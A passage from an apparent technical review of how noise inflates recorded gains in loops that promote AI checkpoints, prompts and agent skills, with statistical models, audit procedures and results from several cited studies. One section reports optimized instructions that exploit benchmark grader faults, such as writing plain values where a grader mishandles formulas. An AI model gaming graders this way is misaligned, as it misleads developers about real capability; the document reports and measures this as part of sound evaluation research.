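False promotions continue, though. With one equally good challenger per round, the loop promotes about 50 of the first 100 challengers. If the incumbent and challenger disagree on 10% of items, the standard deviation of the measured gap on 400 fresh items is 1.6 points, and the average measured gain per promotion is about 1.3 points. A log that added up these gains would show about 63 points of progress, even though the model had not improved. The incumbent's score on the latest test would still be near 50%, so comparing that score with the logged total would expose the error.

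These promotions do no harm because the versions are equally good. The situation changes when challengers are slightly worse than the incumbent, as they often are late in a run. Hu and Tang treat this case in their Proposition 3. They assume that every challenger is worse than the incumbent by the same amount, |μ|, that each round uses fresh items, and that the quality of challengers relative to the incumbent doesn't change. If *p* is the probability of a promotion in one round, true performance falls on average by

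**|μ| × p per round**

and every promotion reports a gain, because the loop accepts nothing else. The probability *p* is the chance that the best challenger's luck exceeds |μ|. It rises with the number of challengers and falls with the number of test items.

For one challenger per round and 10% disagreement on 400 items, the proposition gives these values:

| True effect of each challenger (points) | Chance of promotion | Average reported gain per promotion (points) | Expected true loss over 100 rounds (points) |
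|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 38% | 1.1 | 19 |
| −1 | 26% | 1.0 | 26 |
| −2 | 10% | 0.8 | 21 |
| −4 | 0.5% | 0.5 | 2 |

Small harmful changes do the most damage, because the test almost always rejects a challenger that is 4 points worse. For any test with one challenger per round, the expected loss is greatest when the true harm is about three quarters of the standard deviation of the measured gap. Hu and Tang compare these changes with the nearly neutral mutations of population genetics, which do so little harm that selection often fails to remove them.

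More challengers speed up the drift. If each is 1 point worse and they share half of their error variance, going from one challenger to four raises the chance of a promotion in each round from 26% to about 54%. A larger test slows the drift. With 1,600 items and one challenger, the chance is 10%.

A real loop is unlikely to lose 26 points in this way, since a model that has become much worse should be easier to improve. The proposition describes a stretch of a run in which the supply of changes stays the same. Real challengers also vary in quality. In the prompt experiments, the average later rewrite was 0.2 to 13.5 points worse than its incumbent, depending on the setting, but some rewrites were better.

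Hu and Tang tested single decisions under more realistic conditions by replaying recorded rewrites and drawing fresh items for each decision. With 16 items, the rule that accepts any measured gain promoted a rewrite in 44% of decisions, and 58% of the promoted rewrites scored lower than the incumbent on held-out items. The average decision lowered held-out accuracy by 0.47 points (95% interval 0.03 to 0.82). With 128 items, the average decision raised it by 0.50 points. This supports the prediction that a loop can lower accuracy when its tests are small, even if each test uses fresh items. However, the rewrites came from only a few runs, and the estimates don't account for variation between runs.

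### Three harms with different causes

The calculations separate three kinds of damage, and a loop can suffer one without the others.

| Harm | What it requires | Stored score or reused items | Fresh items each round |
|---|---|---|---|
| The reported progress is too high | The developer reports the scores or gains that decided promotions | Yes, and inflation accumulates | Only in the gains reported at promotions |
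| A better challenger loses | The incumbent keeps a favourable error that the challenger doesn't fully share | Yes | Only through new bad luck |
| A worse model becomes the parent of later ones | Some challengers are worse by an amount too small for the test to detect reliably | Less often once the incumbent's score is inflated | Yes |

An inflated report doesn't change the model. In the calculations with equal versions, the final checkpoint is exactly as good as the first, and a held-out score would correct the report. The harm comes from decisions based on the report, such as continuing a method that doesn't work.

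The loop loses an improvement when it blocks a challenger that is better than the current checkpoint. Late in a run, there may be few such challengers. The loss may persist, because later challengers would have started from the better version.

Of the three consequences, only a worse parent directly lowers the performance of the model in use. A single comparison with fresh noise can produce one, even without sticky luck. The next challengers trained from the worse checkpoint start from its weights and may inherit its faults. For trained checkpoints, this is an inference, because neither the experiments with prompts nor the mathematical models measure how a fault in the weights passes to later checkpoints.

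Lock-in partly protects against this last harm. A challenger that is truly 1 point worse than the incumbent wins only 0.3% of the time against the incumbent's stored score, if the incumbent was chosen as the best of 100 unrelated versions. Testing both versions afresh, still with independent errors, raises that challenger's chance of winning to 39%. It also raises the chance for a challenger that is truly 5 points better from 32% to 92%. Removing the luck helps both good and bad challengers, so the net effect depends on how many of each the loop produces.

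In *Evolutionary Algorithms Are Significantly More Robust to Noise When They Ignore It*, Antipov and Doerr (2024) show how much a stored score can help. They studied an algorithm that holds one string of *n* bits, makes a slightly changed copy, and replaces the string with the copy if the copy's score is at least as high. The score is the number of ones before the first zero. In each evaluation, with probability *q*, noise causes the string to be scored as if one random bit were flipped.

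They prove that with stored scores and one-bit changes, the algorithm finds the best string in at most roughly (1 + *q*)*n*²/(1 − *q*)² steps. If noise affects half of all evaluations (*q* = 1/2), this is about 6*n*², compared with *n*² without noise. They also cite an earlier result by Sudholt for the version that scores the parent again in each round. That version's running time grows faster than any power of *n* once the noise rate exceeds the order of log(*n*)/*n*², which is tiny for long strings.

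The reason is that noise on this problem mostly lowers scores. In a string of 100 bits that starts with 90 ones, noise at *q* = 0.5 flips one of those ones in 45% of evaluations and makes the string look much worse than it is. If that happens when the algorithm scores the parent again, an inferior copy can replace the parent, and the search may lose most of its progress. Noise raises the score only when it flips the first zero, which happens in 0.5% of evaluations. If a stored score is too high, the algorithm can still correct it by finding a string whose true score is that high.

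Model selection lacks the first of these advantages, because a pass/fail test is about as likely to overstate a model's accuracy as understate it when that accuracy is near 50%. It may have the second. Antipov and Doerr argue that ignoring noise works when the search's changes vary more than the noise, because a real improvement can then overtake a lucky score. In the 400-item example, the challengers' true accuracies would have to differ by clearly more than 2.5 points. Differences that large are plausible early in training or between very different recipes, but much less plausible between neighbouring checkpoints late in a run.

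Antipov and Doerr cite two analyses with the opposite result. An algorithm modelled on ant colonies essentially failed on a noisy route-finding problem when it used stored scores, but coped well when it scored its solutions again. Together, these proofs show that neither method is always better, and none of them concerns language models. The closest evidence for model selection is a small comparison by Hu and Tang, with three runs of each kind on one task. Loops with fresh items made twice as many promotions as loops with a reused test, but ended with a smaller real gain.

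## Checking whether recorded gains are real

A promotion log contains only scores that helped to decide promotions, so the gain it shows is a mixture of progress and luck. To separate them, a developer needs scores that had no influence on the loop. An audit has four steps:

1. Before the loop starts, reserve a set of test items. Nobody uses them to choose versions, and the person or model that makes the challengers never sees them.
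2. After the last round, score the starting version and the current version on the reserved items, in one session and with the same settings.
3. While the loop runs, test an unchanged copy of the starting version in every round, as a control.
4. Report the gain on the reserved items with its uncertainty, next to the gain in selection scores.

Reserving items by identification number is not enough, because it can miss duplicates. Hu and Tang reserved items this way and later found that 12 of their held-out questions also appeared, word for word, among the remaining items. The duplicates affected at most two of the 600 held-out items in any run, and removing them changed no conclusion. The risk is greater for a trained checkpoint, because the reserved items must also stay out of the training data.

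The second step includes the starting version because its selection score is also inaccurate. In one of Hu and Tang's experiments, the starting prompt's score on different 16-item sets ranged from 30 points below its held-out score to 7 points above it. A loop that starts from an unluckily low score can record a large gain without improving anything. The recorded gain exceeds the real gain by the inflation in the current version's score minus the inflation in the starting version's score.

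For pass/fail items with one run per version, the uncertainty follows from the paired comparison. If the two versions get different results on a share *d* of the *n* reserved items, and the measured gain is *g*, then

**standard error of the gain ≈ √((d − g²)/n)**

Suppose that out of 400 reserved items, the current version passes 46 that the starting version fails, and fails 30 that the starting version passes. The gain is 16 items, or 4.0 points. The share *d* of items on which the two versions differ is 76/400, which gives a standard error of 2.2 points and a 95% interval from −0.3 to 8.3. The loop has probably made progress, but the interval includes zero, so it may have made none. The interval applies only to these two versions. To find out whether the same procedure would gain as much next time, the developer has to repeat the whole loop.

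### Inflation in loops that rewrite prompts

Hu and Tang measured inflation in a pre-registered study, writing down the design and hypotheses before the first run. Two Qwen2.5 models, with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters, rewrote their own instructions over 20 rounds, with four challengers per round. The tasks were TREC (sorting questions into 50 types), Banking77 (sorting bank customers' messages into 77 intents) and GSM8K. Each loop used the same selection set of 16, 64 or 256 items in every round.

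Each combination of model, task and set size had eight runs with different random seeds. The examples of mistakes shown to the rewriting model came from a separate pool, so a larger selection set improved only the evaluation. The held-out scores came from another 600 items. The table gives the averages at the end of the runs, in points.

| Model and task | Inflation, 16 items | Inflation, 64 items | Inflation, 256 items | Held-out gain, 16 items | Held-out gain, 64 items | Held-out gain, 256 items |
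|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B, TREC | 17.3 | 8.0 | 1.4 | 13.7 | 18.5 | 24.2 |
| 7B, TREC | 16.6 | 5.4 | 1.3 | 14.0 | 19.8 | 20.4 |
| 1.5B, Banking77 | 13.2 | 5.3 | 2.7 | −0.6 | 0.0 | −0.5 |
| 1.5B, GSM8K | 19.6 | 12.2 | 4.9 | 1.5 | −1.1 | 3.1 |

Going from 16 to 256 items reduced the inflation by about 15 points in three of the four settings. On Banking77 the reduction was 10.5 points, which was not quite statistically significant (p = 0.058). A log of selection scores can be very misleading. In the Banking77 loops with 16 items, these scores rose by 12.5 points while held-out accuracy fell slightly.

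A larger selection set also led to better final prompts in 15 of 16 paired runs on TREC. On GSM8K the difference was 1.6 points with a standard error of 2.2, so the study found no clear benefit. More selection items make the record more accurate, but they can't improve the final prompt unless some challenger is better than the current one.

Some of the inflation in the table was there from the start, because the first prompt's score had an error too. After subtracting it and averaging over the four settings, Hu and Tang found this growth:

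| Selection items | Rounds 1–3 | Rounds 4–10 | Rounds 11–20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 7.6 | 11.8 | 13.6 |
| 64 | 3.6 | 5.9 | 7.2 |
| 256 | 0.0 | 0.7 | 1.7 |

Inflation in the experiments grew quickly and then slowed, as in the inheritance model for the 400-item test, but it stayed much smaller relative to the noise. With 16 items, 13.6 points is roughly one standard error of a single score. The inheritance model, with four challengers per round, reached about 11 points after 20 rounds, which is more than four standard errors on its larger test. The difference is probably because the model assumed equally good challengers, while most later rewrites in the experiments were harmful, so a lucky one first had to make up for a real loss.

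These loops generated answers without random sampling and stored the result for each prompt and item. The same prompt therefore always had the same score within a run, and the inflation was mostly item error. On GSM8K, the way the server grouped requests changed up to 9.8% of the starting prompt's answers between runs, so those scores also contain some run noise.

### Why the pattern fits lock-in but doesn't prove it

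When a checkpoint replaced an incumbent that had already won on the same items, its recorded gain overstated the real gain by only about half as much as Hu and Tang's model predicts for fresh items. This is consistent with lock-in.

Delayed first promotions, in which the starting prompt survived one or more rounds before a challenger replaced it, complicate the explanation. With 16 items, their recorded gains were 6.3 points too high, compared with 9.6 in the model. Selection had not inflated the starting prompt's score at that point, but a starting prompt that happens to suit the chosen items is more likely to survive the first rounds, so delayed promotions would tend to replace lucky starting prompts. With only ten such promotions, the difference from the model could also be chance.

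We would expect both patterns if an incumbent's luck acts as a threshold. They could also arise if the model's assumptions about later challengers, which came from a pilot study, don't suit these runs. Hu and Tang didn't run a direct test, which would replace the incumbent's inflated score with an unbiased one, change nothing else, and count how many more real improvements the loop accepts.

### Starting from a good prompt

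A loop that starts from a one-sentence instruction can make easy gains that are usually unavailable to a developer with a mature model. Hu and Tang therefore restarted the loop from a competent prompt with a newer model, Qwen3.5-4B. They also studied two published prompt optimizers, GEPA and MIPROv2. GEPA keeps a pool of prompts, rewrites them by reflecting on failures, and returns the one with the best validation score. MIPROv2 first writes a fixed set of prompts, then searches among them. Both use the validation score as the selection score.

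| Search | Task | Recorded gain, 16 items | Held-out gain, 16 items | Recorded gain, 256 items | Held-out gain, 256 items |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loop, competent start | TREC | 14.8 | −1.5 | 6.0 | 4.6 |
| Loop, competent start | Banking77 | 11.7 | 0.2 | 3.6 | 2.0 |
| GEPA, strong start | TREC | 25.0 | 1.6 | 3.0 | 0.8 |
| GEPA, strong start | Banking77 | 25.0 | 4.1 | 3.7 | 1.9 |
| GEPA, one-sentence start | TREC | 45.0 | 18.5 | 17.0 | 19.0 |
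| GEPA, one-sentence start | Banking77 | 22.5 | 3.7 | 4.5 | 0.8 |
| MIPROv2, one-sentence start | TREC | 11.2 | 5.8 | 12.1 | 11.4 |
| MIPROv2, one-sentence start | Banking77 | 5.0 | −1.6 | 2.5 | 0.1 |

With 16 items, the loops that started from a competent prompt recorded average gains of 12 to 15 points but made no clear progress. Each average covers eight runs, but Hu and Tang decided to add the last four after seeing the first four, so they treat the combined result as exploratory. The optimizer results come from five runs each.

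A larger validation set did not increase GEPA's held-out gains. When GEPA started from a one-sentence prompt, both groups of searches had the same number of evaluations, so the searches with 16 validation items could try far more prompts (91 in the pool, against 9 with 256 items). More search apparently made up for worse selection, although the recorded gain on TREC was 26.5 points too high with 16 items. MIPROv2 chose from almost the same proposed prompts with either set size, and the larger set doubled its held-out gain on TREC.

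This problem affects the validation score that a GEPA user sees during a run. It doesn't discredit GEPA's published results, because those are accuracies on separate test sets.

### How many items to reserve

Hu and Tang also tested the audit. They took the incumbent entering the last round of each run, estimated its gain over the starting prompt in several ways, and compared the estimates with its gain on 300 other held-out items. This table gives the typical size of the error (the root-mean-square error, in points) for each selection-set size.

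| Estimate of the gain | Extra evaluations | 16 selection items | 64 selection items | 256 selection items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded gain | 0 | 15.5 | 9.0 | 4.7 |
| Audit on 16 items | 32 | 10.7 | 11.9 | 12.3 |
| Audit on 64 items | 128 | 5.7 | 6.3 | 6.7 |
| Audit on 128 items | 256 | 4.4 | 4.9 | 5.1 |

For loops with 16 selection items, a 64-item audit removed an average bias of 10.8 points and reduced the typical error from 15.5 to 5.7 points. The audit used 128 evaluations, a tenth as many as the loop had used on its challengers. But the average real gain in those runs was only 6.2 points, so the audit's typical error was about as large as the gain itself.

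A small audit can be less accurate than the gain recorded in the log. With 256 selection items, the recorded gain was typically off by 4.7 points and the 64-item audit by 6.7. However, the audit was right on average, while the recorded gain was on average 1.8 points too high. Developers need several hundred reserved items to confirm a gain of a few points, as Hu and Tang also conclude.

Shrinking each winner's lead according to the reliable share *h*², estimated from the loop's own results, removed most of the bias in the recorded gain on average and required no extra tests. In individual settings it still left errors from −8.5 to +5.8 points, because the shared error that builds up on a reused set affects all challengers and so doesn't appear in the differences between them.

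*Towards reliable LLM evaluation* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents SIREN, a related method that addresses the uncertainty of the final report. According to Hu and Tang, SIREN measures how optimistic a score becomes when an adaptive search reuses benchmark items, and uses held-out splits to give corrected statistical inference. The inference covers the whole procedure of tuning a system and then deploying the result, and it assumes a fixed shortlist and stabilized selection. A promotion loop keeps making new challengers from its latest winner, so a developer should check that these assumptions hold before using SIREN's intervals.

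### Testing old promotions again

Repeated runs on the original items can't reveal item error, but they require no new items, and a developer can do them after the loop has finished if the old versions still exist.

Zeng and colleagues did this for 16 runs on Terminal-Bench, eight with GEPA and eight with SkillOpt-Lite, which edits a document of instructions for an agent. During the loops, each version attempted 18 validation tasks once. Afterwards, they tested every version from every round eight times on the same tasks. By the end, the recorded gains were between 6.9 and 9.0 points, depending on the method and model. The re-measured changes were between −3.2 and +0.4 points.

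Nearly all the apparent progress was therefore run noise. If the average of *p*(1 − *p*) over the tasks is 0.125, as for the example checkpoint earlier, run noise alone gives a test with 18 attempts a standard error of 8.3 points. The recorded gains are about one standard error, so gains of this size are unsurprising. The re-measured scores may still be too high for other tasks, since re-measuring on the same 18 tasks keeps any advantage specific to them.

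All the runs started from the same version, but they ended with different true quality. By the last round, the standard deviation between runs of one method was 2.0 to 4.9 points (a variance of 4.2 to 24.5 squared points). Since the average version didn't improve, this spread seems more likely to come from repeated promotions of slightly better and slightly worse versions than from some runs finding improvements and others not.

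Zeng and colleagues examined single choices to see how such mistakes arise. In the comparison mentioned earlier, where the higher-scoring of two skills was the better one 49.7% of the time, an agent attempted each task 8 to 15 times with each of 100 skills. The researchers took the score from the first attempt and used the remaining attempts to measure true quality. The selection rules of GEPA and SkillOpt-Lite, which used two attempts, picked the better skill 48.6% of the time. Language models that judged the full record of an attempt did no better, at 45.4 to 49.0%.

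A single attempt can't be expected to do much better. If one skill solves a task 55% of the time and another 45%, trying each once and breaking ties with a coin toss picks the better skill 55% of the time. The result shows that a very small test is nearly useless for detecting small differences, but it doesn't show how well a larger test would work.

It also matters whether there were good skills to find. In a second set of 100 skills, tested 160 times each, the best skill passed 57.5% of attempts and the average skill passed 49.2%. Luck could explain this lead, because with run noise of 2.8 to 4.0 points, the best of 100 equally good skills would score 7 to 10 points above the average. Zeng and colleagues take the lead as a sign that a single skill can help on many tasks. Their better evidence comes from choosing the best skill separately for each task, which gave a success rate 3.3 to 3.4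 points higher than the same calculation would give for equally good skills. Useful skills therefore probably existed but were only slightly better.

All of these results concern agents with frozen weights on Terminal-Bench. The selection test used one model, and the re-scored runs used two.

### Trained checkpoints

In *RSIBench-Data*, Meng, Du and colleagues (2026) studied loops that do change weights. Each of four AI agents designed training data for a 35-billion-parameter Qwen model, trained a checkpoint, saw its score, and revised the data. Each agent did one run on each of six benchmarks, for 24 runs in total. Every checkpoint was trained from the same base model, so the agents carried over ideas about data from earlier checkpoints but not the weights themselves.

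At the end, each agent submitted one checkpoint for an official evaluation. In all 12 runs on GPQA (science questions), AIME (competition mathematics) and Terminal-Bench, the agent submitted a checkpoint with the run's best selection score. Meng and colleagues recommend this because later checkpoints are often worse. It protects a good checkpoint from being overwritten, but it is also the selection rule from the best-of-many calculation, so the submitted checkpoint's selection score tends to be inflated.

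The official scores seem to offer only a weak check on whether the best selection scores were inflated. The two differed by 3.89 points on average. Meng and colleagues state both scores for seven of the 12 runs. Of those, the official score was lower in four, including a fall from 64% to 52% on GPQA, and higher in three. The average change across the seven was −1.3 points, with a standard error of about 2.4, which is compatible with no inflation and also with an inflation of several points.

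The official evaluation used the same tasks as the selection scores, in fresh environments, so it can reveal run noise, but even with more runs it could not reveal item error. Meng and colleagues acknowledge that their scores don't show how the checkpoints would do on held-out tasks.

Two of their other figures need careful reading for the same reason. A later checkpoint outscored the first in 14 of 24 runs, or 58%, which they count as improvement from feedback. If all the checkpoints in a run were equally good, each would be equally likely to have the top score. Half the runs had at least five scored checkpoints and the rest had at least two, so without ties a later one would score highest in at least 65% of runs by chance. They also report that of the 23 runs that continued after their best score, 18 ended below it and five matched it. None could have ended above it, because a higher score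 would have become the new best.

Some gains are still much too large to be noise. On AIME, one agent's first eight checkpoints scored 15% or less, and the next scored 55%. The submitted checkpoint from that run scored 49% officially, compared with 30% for the base model. A jump that large hardly needs an audit for run noise, though only tests on new problems could show how far it generalizes.

### What an unchanged version can reveal

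*Trace Evolution Bench* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for self-improving agents, includes the control from step 3. An agent collects experience in three rounds, and a method rewrites its instructions after each one. The new instructions replace the old ones only if the score on 20 validation tasks doesn't fall. Another 40 held-out tasks don't affect that decision. In the control runs, the agent goes through the same rounds with its instructions unchanged.

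In each of three control runs with DeepSeek v4 Pro, the unchanged agent received four held-out scores on coding tasks. The gaps between the highest and lowest scores in the three runs were 7.5, 5.0 and 12.5 points. Without the control, a developer could easily mistake a change of that size for the effect of an update.

Li and colleagues subtract the control's change from each method's gain, and count the result as improvement only if it exceeds the span of the control's scores. Seven of nine method runs passed with DeepSeek, but only two passed with GLM and one with MiniMax. No method passed in every run with all three models. They also check that the method and the control start from similar scores. In one MiniMax run, the method's gain exceeded the control's change by 45 points, but they excluded the comparison because the method had started 10 points lower.

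A method that does nothing would still pass this rule roughly 15% of the time, assuming all scores vary independently by the same amount. Seven passes in nine would be very unlikely at that rate if the results were independent, but they aren't, because three methods share each control run.

Much of the apparent success also came from a fall in the control's scores. The methods' held-out scores rose by 4.4 points on average, while the unchanged agents' scores fell by 6.7, a difference of 11.1 points. Subtracting the fall is right if something affected all runs in the same way, such as a change in the service that hosts the model. If the fall was bad luck, subtracting it overstates the methods' gains. Testing the control several times at both the start and the end would make this correction more reliable.

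Retesting an unchanged version as a control can't replace reserved items. The control measures run noise and changes in the testing procedure, but it doesn't measure the inflation that comes from selecting new versions that happen to suit the chosen items, because the control itself never changes. In Hu and Tang's loops, which stored each prompt's answers, the starting prompt would have shown no change over 20 rounds, even though the promoted prompts' scores were inflated by 13 to 20 points in the smallest test.

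Testing an almost unchanged checkpoint can reveal faults in the procedure. In a separate experiment by Meng and colleagues, an agent trained a Kimi-K2.6 model for a single step on one short example, with a negligible learning rate, to test whether training itself did damage. The trained model solved 22% of 100 programming tasks, compared with 33% for the untouched model. The gap is about 1.8 standard errors if all the variation is independent, and more if many tasks have the same result every time. A plausible cause is a difference in how the two models were served, which would also affect the comparison for every other checkpoint in that run. The agent submitted this checkpoint because it had the highest selection score.

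*Phantom gains* (Xu, Yan and colleagues, 2026) applies a similar idea to self-training, in which a model learns from its own outputs. Hu and Tang describe the paper as an audit against a measured null, and cite it for the finding that gains from self-training can be artifacts of the evaluation. A null is the result expected if there were no real improvement, and measuring it avoids assuming a particular distribution of noise. A developer could measure one for a promotion loop by entering copies of the incumbent as challengers and applying the usual promotion rule. Any gain the loop then records comes from run noise or the procedure.

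### Gains that survive the audit without being useful

Reserved items and controls can't detect a fault in the grading. Zeng and colleagues looked for such faults in the largest reported gains of prompt and skill optimizers on 12 benchmarks. They searched the optimized instructions for the one rule that seemed most responsible for each gain, and added only that rule to the original agent. In 27 cases with a reported gain of more than 3 points, the rule reproduced a median of 90% of the gain.

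The rules typically exploited how a benchmark awarded marks, for example by using the only answer format that the grader accepted. One spreadsheet benchmark's grader treated every formula as an empty cell, so an agent that wrote plain values would score higher without being any better at spreadsheets. Such a gain is much larger than the noise and appears on every new item. When the group repaired the graders and rescored the same versions, the median gain fell from 17.6 points to 0.8.

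## Re-testing with fresh noise at each comparison

A loop that stores the incumbent's winning score also stores the luck in that score. Testing the incumbent again before each comparison replaces the old run noise with new run noise, which removes the luck that came from the old noise. However, a good incumbent can now lose its place in any round because of an unlucky test.

### Three ways to score the incumbent

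Suppose every score has a standard error of 1 and all errors are independent. The loop tests one challenger per round and promotes it if it scores higher than the incumbent. The incumbent won its place with a score 2 standard errors above its true performance, and 20 challengers follow. The loop could do any of these:

- keep using the stored winning score
- test the incumbent again each round and use only the newest score
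- test the incumbent again each round and use the average of all its scores since promotion, leaving out the winning score

With the stored score, an equally good challenger wins only if its own luck exceeds 2 standard errors. It fails 97.7% of the time, so the incumbent survives all 20 challengers with probability 0.977²⁰, or 63%. If the incumbent gets a new score each round, an equally good challenger has a 50% chance of winning, so the incumbent survives all 20 with probability (1/2)²⁰, about one in a million.

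Fresh noise can also remove an incumbent that deserves its place. If the incumbent is truly better than each challenger by 1 standard error, which is a valuable lead of 2.5 points on the 400-item test, the gap between two fresh scores averages 1 standard error and has a standard deviation of √2 standard errors. The incumbent wins a single comparison 76% of the time, but more often than not it loses its place within three rounds, and it survives 20 rounds only 0.4% of the time.

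| Incumbent's score | Survives 20 equal challengers | Survives 20 challengers that are worse by 1 standard error | Chance that a challenger better by 1 standard error wins one comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stored, 2 standard errors too high | 63% | 97% | 16% |
| New each round | 1 in a million | 0.4% | 76% |
| Average of later scores | about 1 in 10,000 | about 5% | 76% at first, rising towards 84% |

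Averaging the incumbent's scores helps only to a limited extent. Even if the incumbent's true performance were known exactly, each challenger would still be tested only once, and one lucky challenger in 20 is enough to replace the incumbent. To protect a lead of 1 standard error, the loop has to average the challengers' scores too. If both models get eight fresh tests per round, the better incumbent survives 20 rounds 63% of the time. With 16 tests each, that rises to 95%.

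The average must leave out the winning score because the loop selected that score for being high. Averaging it with three later scores would leave a quarter of its luck, which is 0.5 standard errors in this example. The later scores also carry a little luck from one round to the next because each new average includes them, so an incumbent with averaged scores outlasts equal challengers more often than one with a new score each round.

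Re-testing adds one evaluation per round. This doubles the number of evaluations in a loop with one challenger per round, but increases it by only a quarter in a loop with four.

### What re-testing needs in order to work

These figures assume that each new test draws a completely new error, but on a fixed set of items, only the run noise is new. In the earlier example, half the variance of a checkpoint's error on 400 items came from run noise and half from item error. If its winning score was 5 points too high, then on average 2.5 of those points came from the choice of items. Every further test on the same items is expected to be 2.5 points too high, and only new items can remove that error. With 2.5 points of item error left, the incumbent survives 20 equally good but unrelated challengers about 1% of the time. That is far below 63%, but about ten thousand times higher than with fully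 independent errors.

Loops that store each version's answers, as Hu and Tang's did, have no run noise to refresh.

The errors also have to be independent from one test to the next, apart from anything that affects both versions equally. Tian, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Harness Evolution Hits a Ceiling*, found that the same agent's score could differ by up to 0.05 between nights, on a scale from 0 to 1, even with the serving software held fixed. The average of four runs on one night typically had a standard error of 0.012. In one case, a version that had scored 0.535 in a single run scored between 0.44 and 0.46 four days later. Such a shift cancels if the incumbent and the challenger are tested in the same session, but not if the incumbent's score is from last week, which is a reason to re-test even when selection luck is small.

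Finally, nobody may repeat a comparison and keep the best result. An equally good challenger has a 50% chance of winning one fresh comparison, but an 87.5% chance of winning at least one of three. The loop needs a fixed rule, independent of the score, for rerunning tests that crash or time out. Deliberate resubmission is a more serious problem, especially on safety tests.

### A loop that measures the incumbent again

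Tian and colleagues used an automated loop to improve the software around two frozen Qwen3.5 models, with 4 and 9 billion parameters. The benchmark was DeepPlanning, in which an agent plans trips under several constraints. In each round, another language model proposed two changes, and the loop scored each by averaging four runs on 48 development tasks. When the loop promoted a change, it ran the new incumbent four more times. It used this second score, which the group calls a fresh anchor, as the baseline for the next round.

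The group adopted this procedure after an earlier run with the larger model went wrong. One lucky evaluation had set the incumbent's score too high, and the loop then rejected eight challengers in a row, even though their scores were all within noise of the incumbent's.

These are some of the scores from the later runs:

| Model | Round | Score that won promotion | Fresh score of the same version |
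|---|---|---|---|
| 4B | 8 | 0.316 | 0.282 |
| 4B | 10 | 0.327 | 0.288 |
| 4B | 11 | 0.323 | 0.305 |
| 9B | 1 | 0.380 | 0.377 |
| 9B | 2 | 0.379 | 0.366 |
| 9B | 3 | 0.374 | 0.390 |

The smaller model's winning scores were 0.030 too high on average, while the larger model's were right on average. The larger model's three rows cover all of its promotions, but the smaller model's cover only three of ten, which Tian and colleagues quote to illustrate the winner's curse. Choosing the better of two equal challengers should inflate a four-run score by only about 0.007. Ordinary noise would make the three largest of ten gaps roughly 0.03, 0.02 and 0.02, so if the quoted gaps are the three largest, they are weak evidence for a bias larger than 0.007.

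Still, the scores illustrate how relying on a stored score could lead a loop to the wrong choice. If the loop had stored the 0.327 from round 10 and required a higher score, it would have rejected the round-11 version at 0.323. In the fresh scores, that version led by 0.305 to 0.288, although a lead of 0.017 is within the noise.

The loop took a fresh score only after a promotion. If it rejected both challengers, it reused the old score in the next round. This is much better than storing the winning score, because the fresh score was not selected for being high. But the fresh score can still be lucky, and once stored, it has a 1/21 chance (about 5%) of beating 20 equally good challengers in a row, since each of the 21 scores is equally likely to be the highest.

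Something like this may have happened at the end of the larger model's run. The incumbent's last fresh score was 0.390, and the loop reused that score for two rounds. It rejected four challengers that scored between 0.018 and 0.033 lower, although Tian and colleagues treat differences below 0.035 as noise. The same incumbent later scored 0.404 and 0.366 on the same tasks on other nights, so it is hard to tell whether 0.390 was too high. Measuring the incumbent again in the last two rounds would have helped.

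All these scores come from the same 48 tasks, so fresh anchors couldn't remove item error. The group checked for it with 72 held-out tasks. The smaller model's agent gained 0.143 on the development tasks and 0.133 on the held-out ones, and the larger model's agent gained 0.056 and 0.119, respectively. These gains show little sign of inflation from the choice of tasks, though the held-out scores of the final versions came from a different night.

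The evidence that fresh anchors prevented lock-in is weaker. It consists of one run that got stuck before the change and later runs that did not. Nobody ran the same loop with and without fresh anchors from the same starting point.

### A loop that stores the incumbent's record

*CoTrace* (2026) is closer to checkpoint selection, because its loop promotes trained weights as well as changes to the surrounding software. The supervised version trains each new checkpoint from the incumbent's weights. Every challenger attempts the same 102 command-line tasks once, and the loop compares its results, task by task, with the incumbent's results from its own promotion test. The challenger wins if it newly solves more tasks than it newly fails. It can also win some ties, provided its test ran without technical faults.

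None of the published algorithms re-tests the incumbent. The researchers did run some versions more than once, but they used those results to estimate noise and draw progress charts. Promotion decisions therefore still use the result that won the incumbent its place, including any luck in that result.

Re-testing could change a score even though the model always chose its most probable next word. Repeated tests typically differed by about two tasks, and by five in the worst case, which affected a promotion. With a 4-billion-parameter model, one version of the software solved 61 tasks in its first test and 66 in its promotion test. The loop promoted it because 66 beat the incumbent's stored score of 65. The average of the two tests, 63.5, would not have been enough.

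A longer sequence in the supervised run with a 9-billion-parameter model looks like lock-in. A change to the software raised the score from 82 to 86, and the loop then rejected six challengers in a row, with scores of 84, 82, 85, 80, 83 and 82. Three of them were newly trained checkpoints. The loop accepted the next checkpoint, which scored 88.

How many of those rejections were mistakes depends on how lucky the incumbent's 86 was. If repeated tests of it averaged 84, one of the six challengers outscored it and another tied. If they averaged 81, five outscored it. *CoTrace* offers another explanation for the rejections, that later challengers were worse because the loop had retired most of the tasks it could learn from. Both explanations could be true. One more test of the incumbent would have taken 1.5 to 2 hours on eight GPUs, or 12 to 16 GPU-hours, compared with an average of 47 GPU-hours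 for a whole iteration of this loop. Since the incumbent stayed the same, the loop could have used that test's result in all six comparisons and averaged it with further tests if needed.

### Repeated runs of a small pipeline

McAndrews (2026), in *Feedback Over Form*, searched for good combinations of small language models that write, run and repair code. In each generation, the search tested 20 combinations on 25 programming problems and kept the top two. The problems changed between generations, so the search re-tested the survivors on new problems each time.

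With only 25 problems, this did not make the scores reliable. The winner of one search solved 22 of its 25 problems, and the winner of another solved 21. But on the full HumanEval benchmark of 164 problems, the second winner solved more, averaging 98.2 problems over five runs compared with 93.8 for the first.

McAndrews also compared single runs on the full benchmark with five-run averages:

| Configuration | Single run | Average of five runs | Standard deviation between runs |
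|---|---|---|---|
| One model, no repair | 82 | 76.6 | 3.7 |
| Small writer, larger repairer | 101 | 93.6 | 3.0 |
| Same model writes and repairs | 99 | 94.0 | 2.7 |
| Best combination from the search | 106 | 98.2 | 3.4 |

The single runs scored 5 to 8 problems higher, or 3 to 5 percentage points. McAndrews describes this as inflation of 5 to 7%, measured relative to the score. He concludes that a search based on single evaluations selects lucky combinations, and recommends averaging three to five runs or removing the randomness from the models' answers. One search removed the randomness, and its winner later solved 89.8 problems on average, fewer than the winners of the other two searches. The later tests used random answers again, so this single search is weak evidence against removing the randomness. McAndrews did not try averaging several runs during a search.

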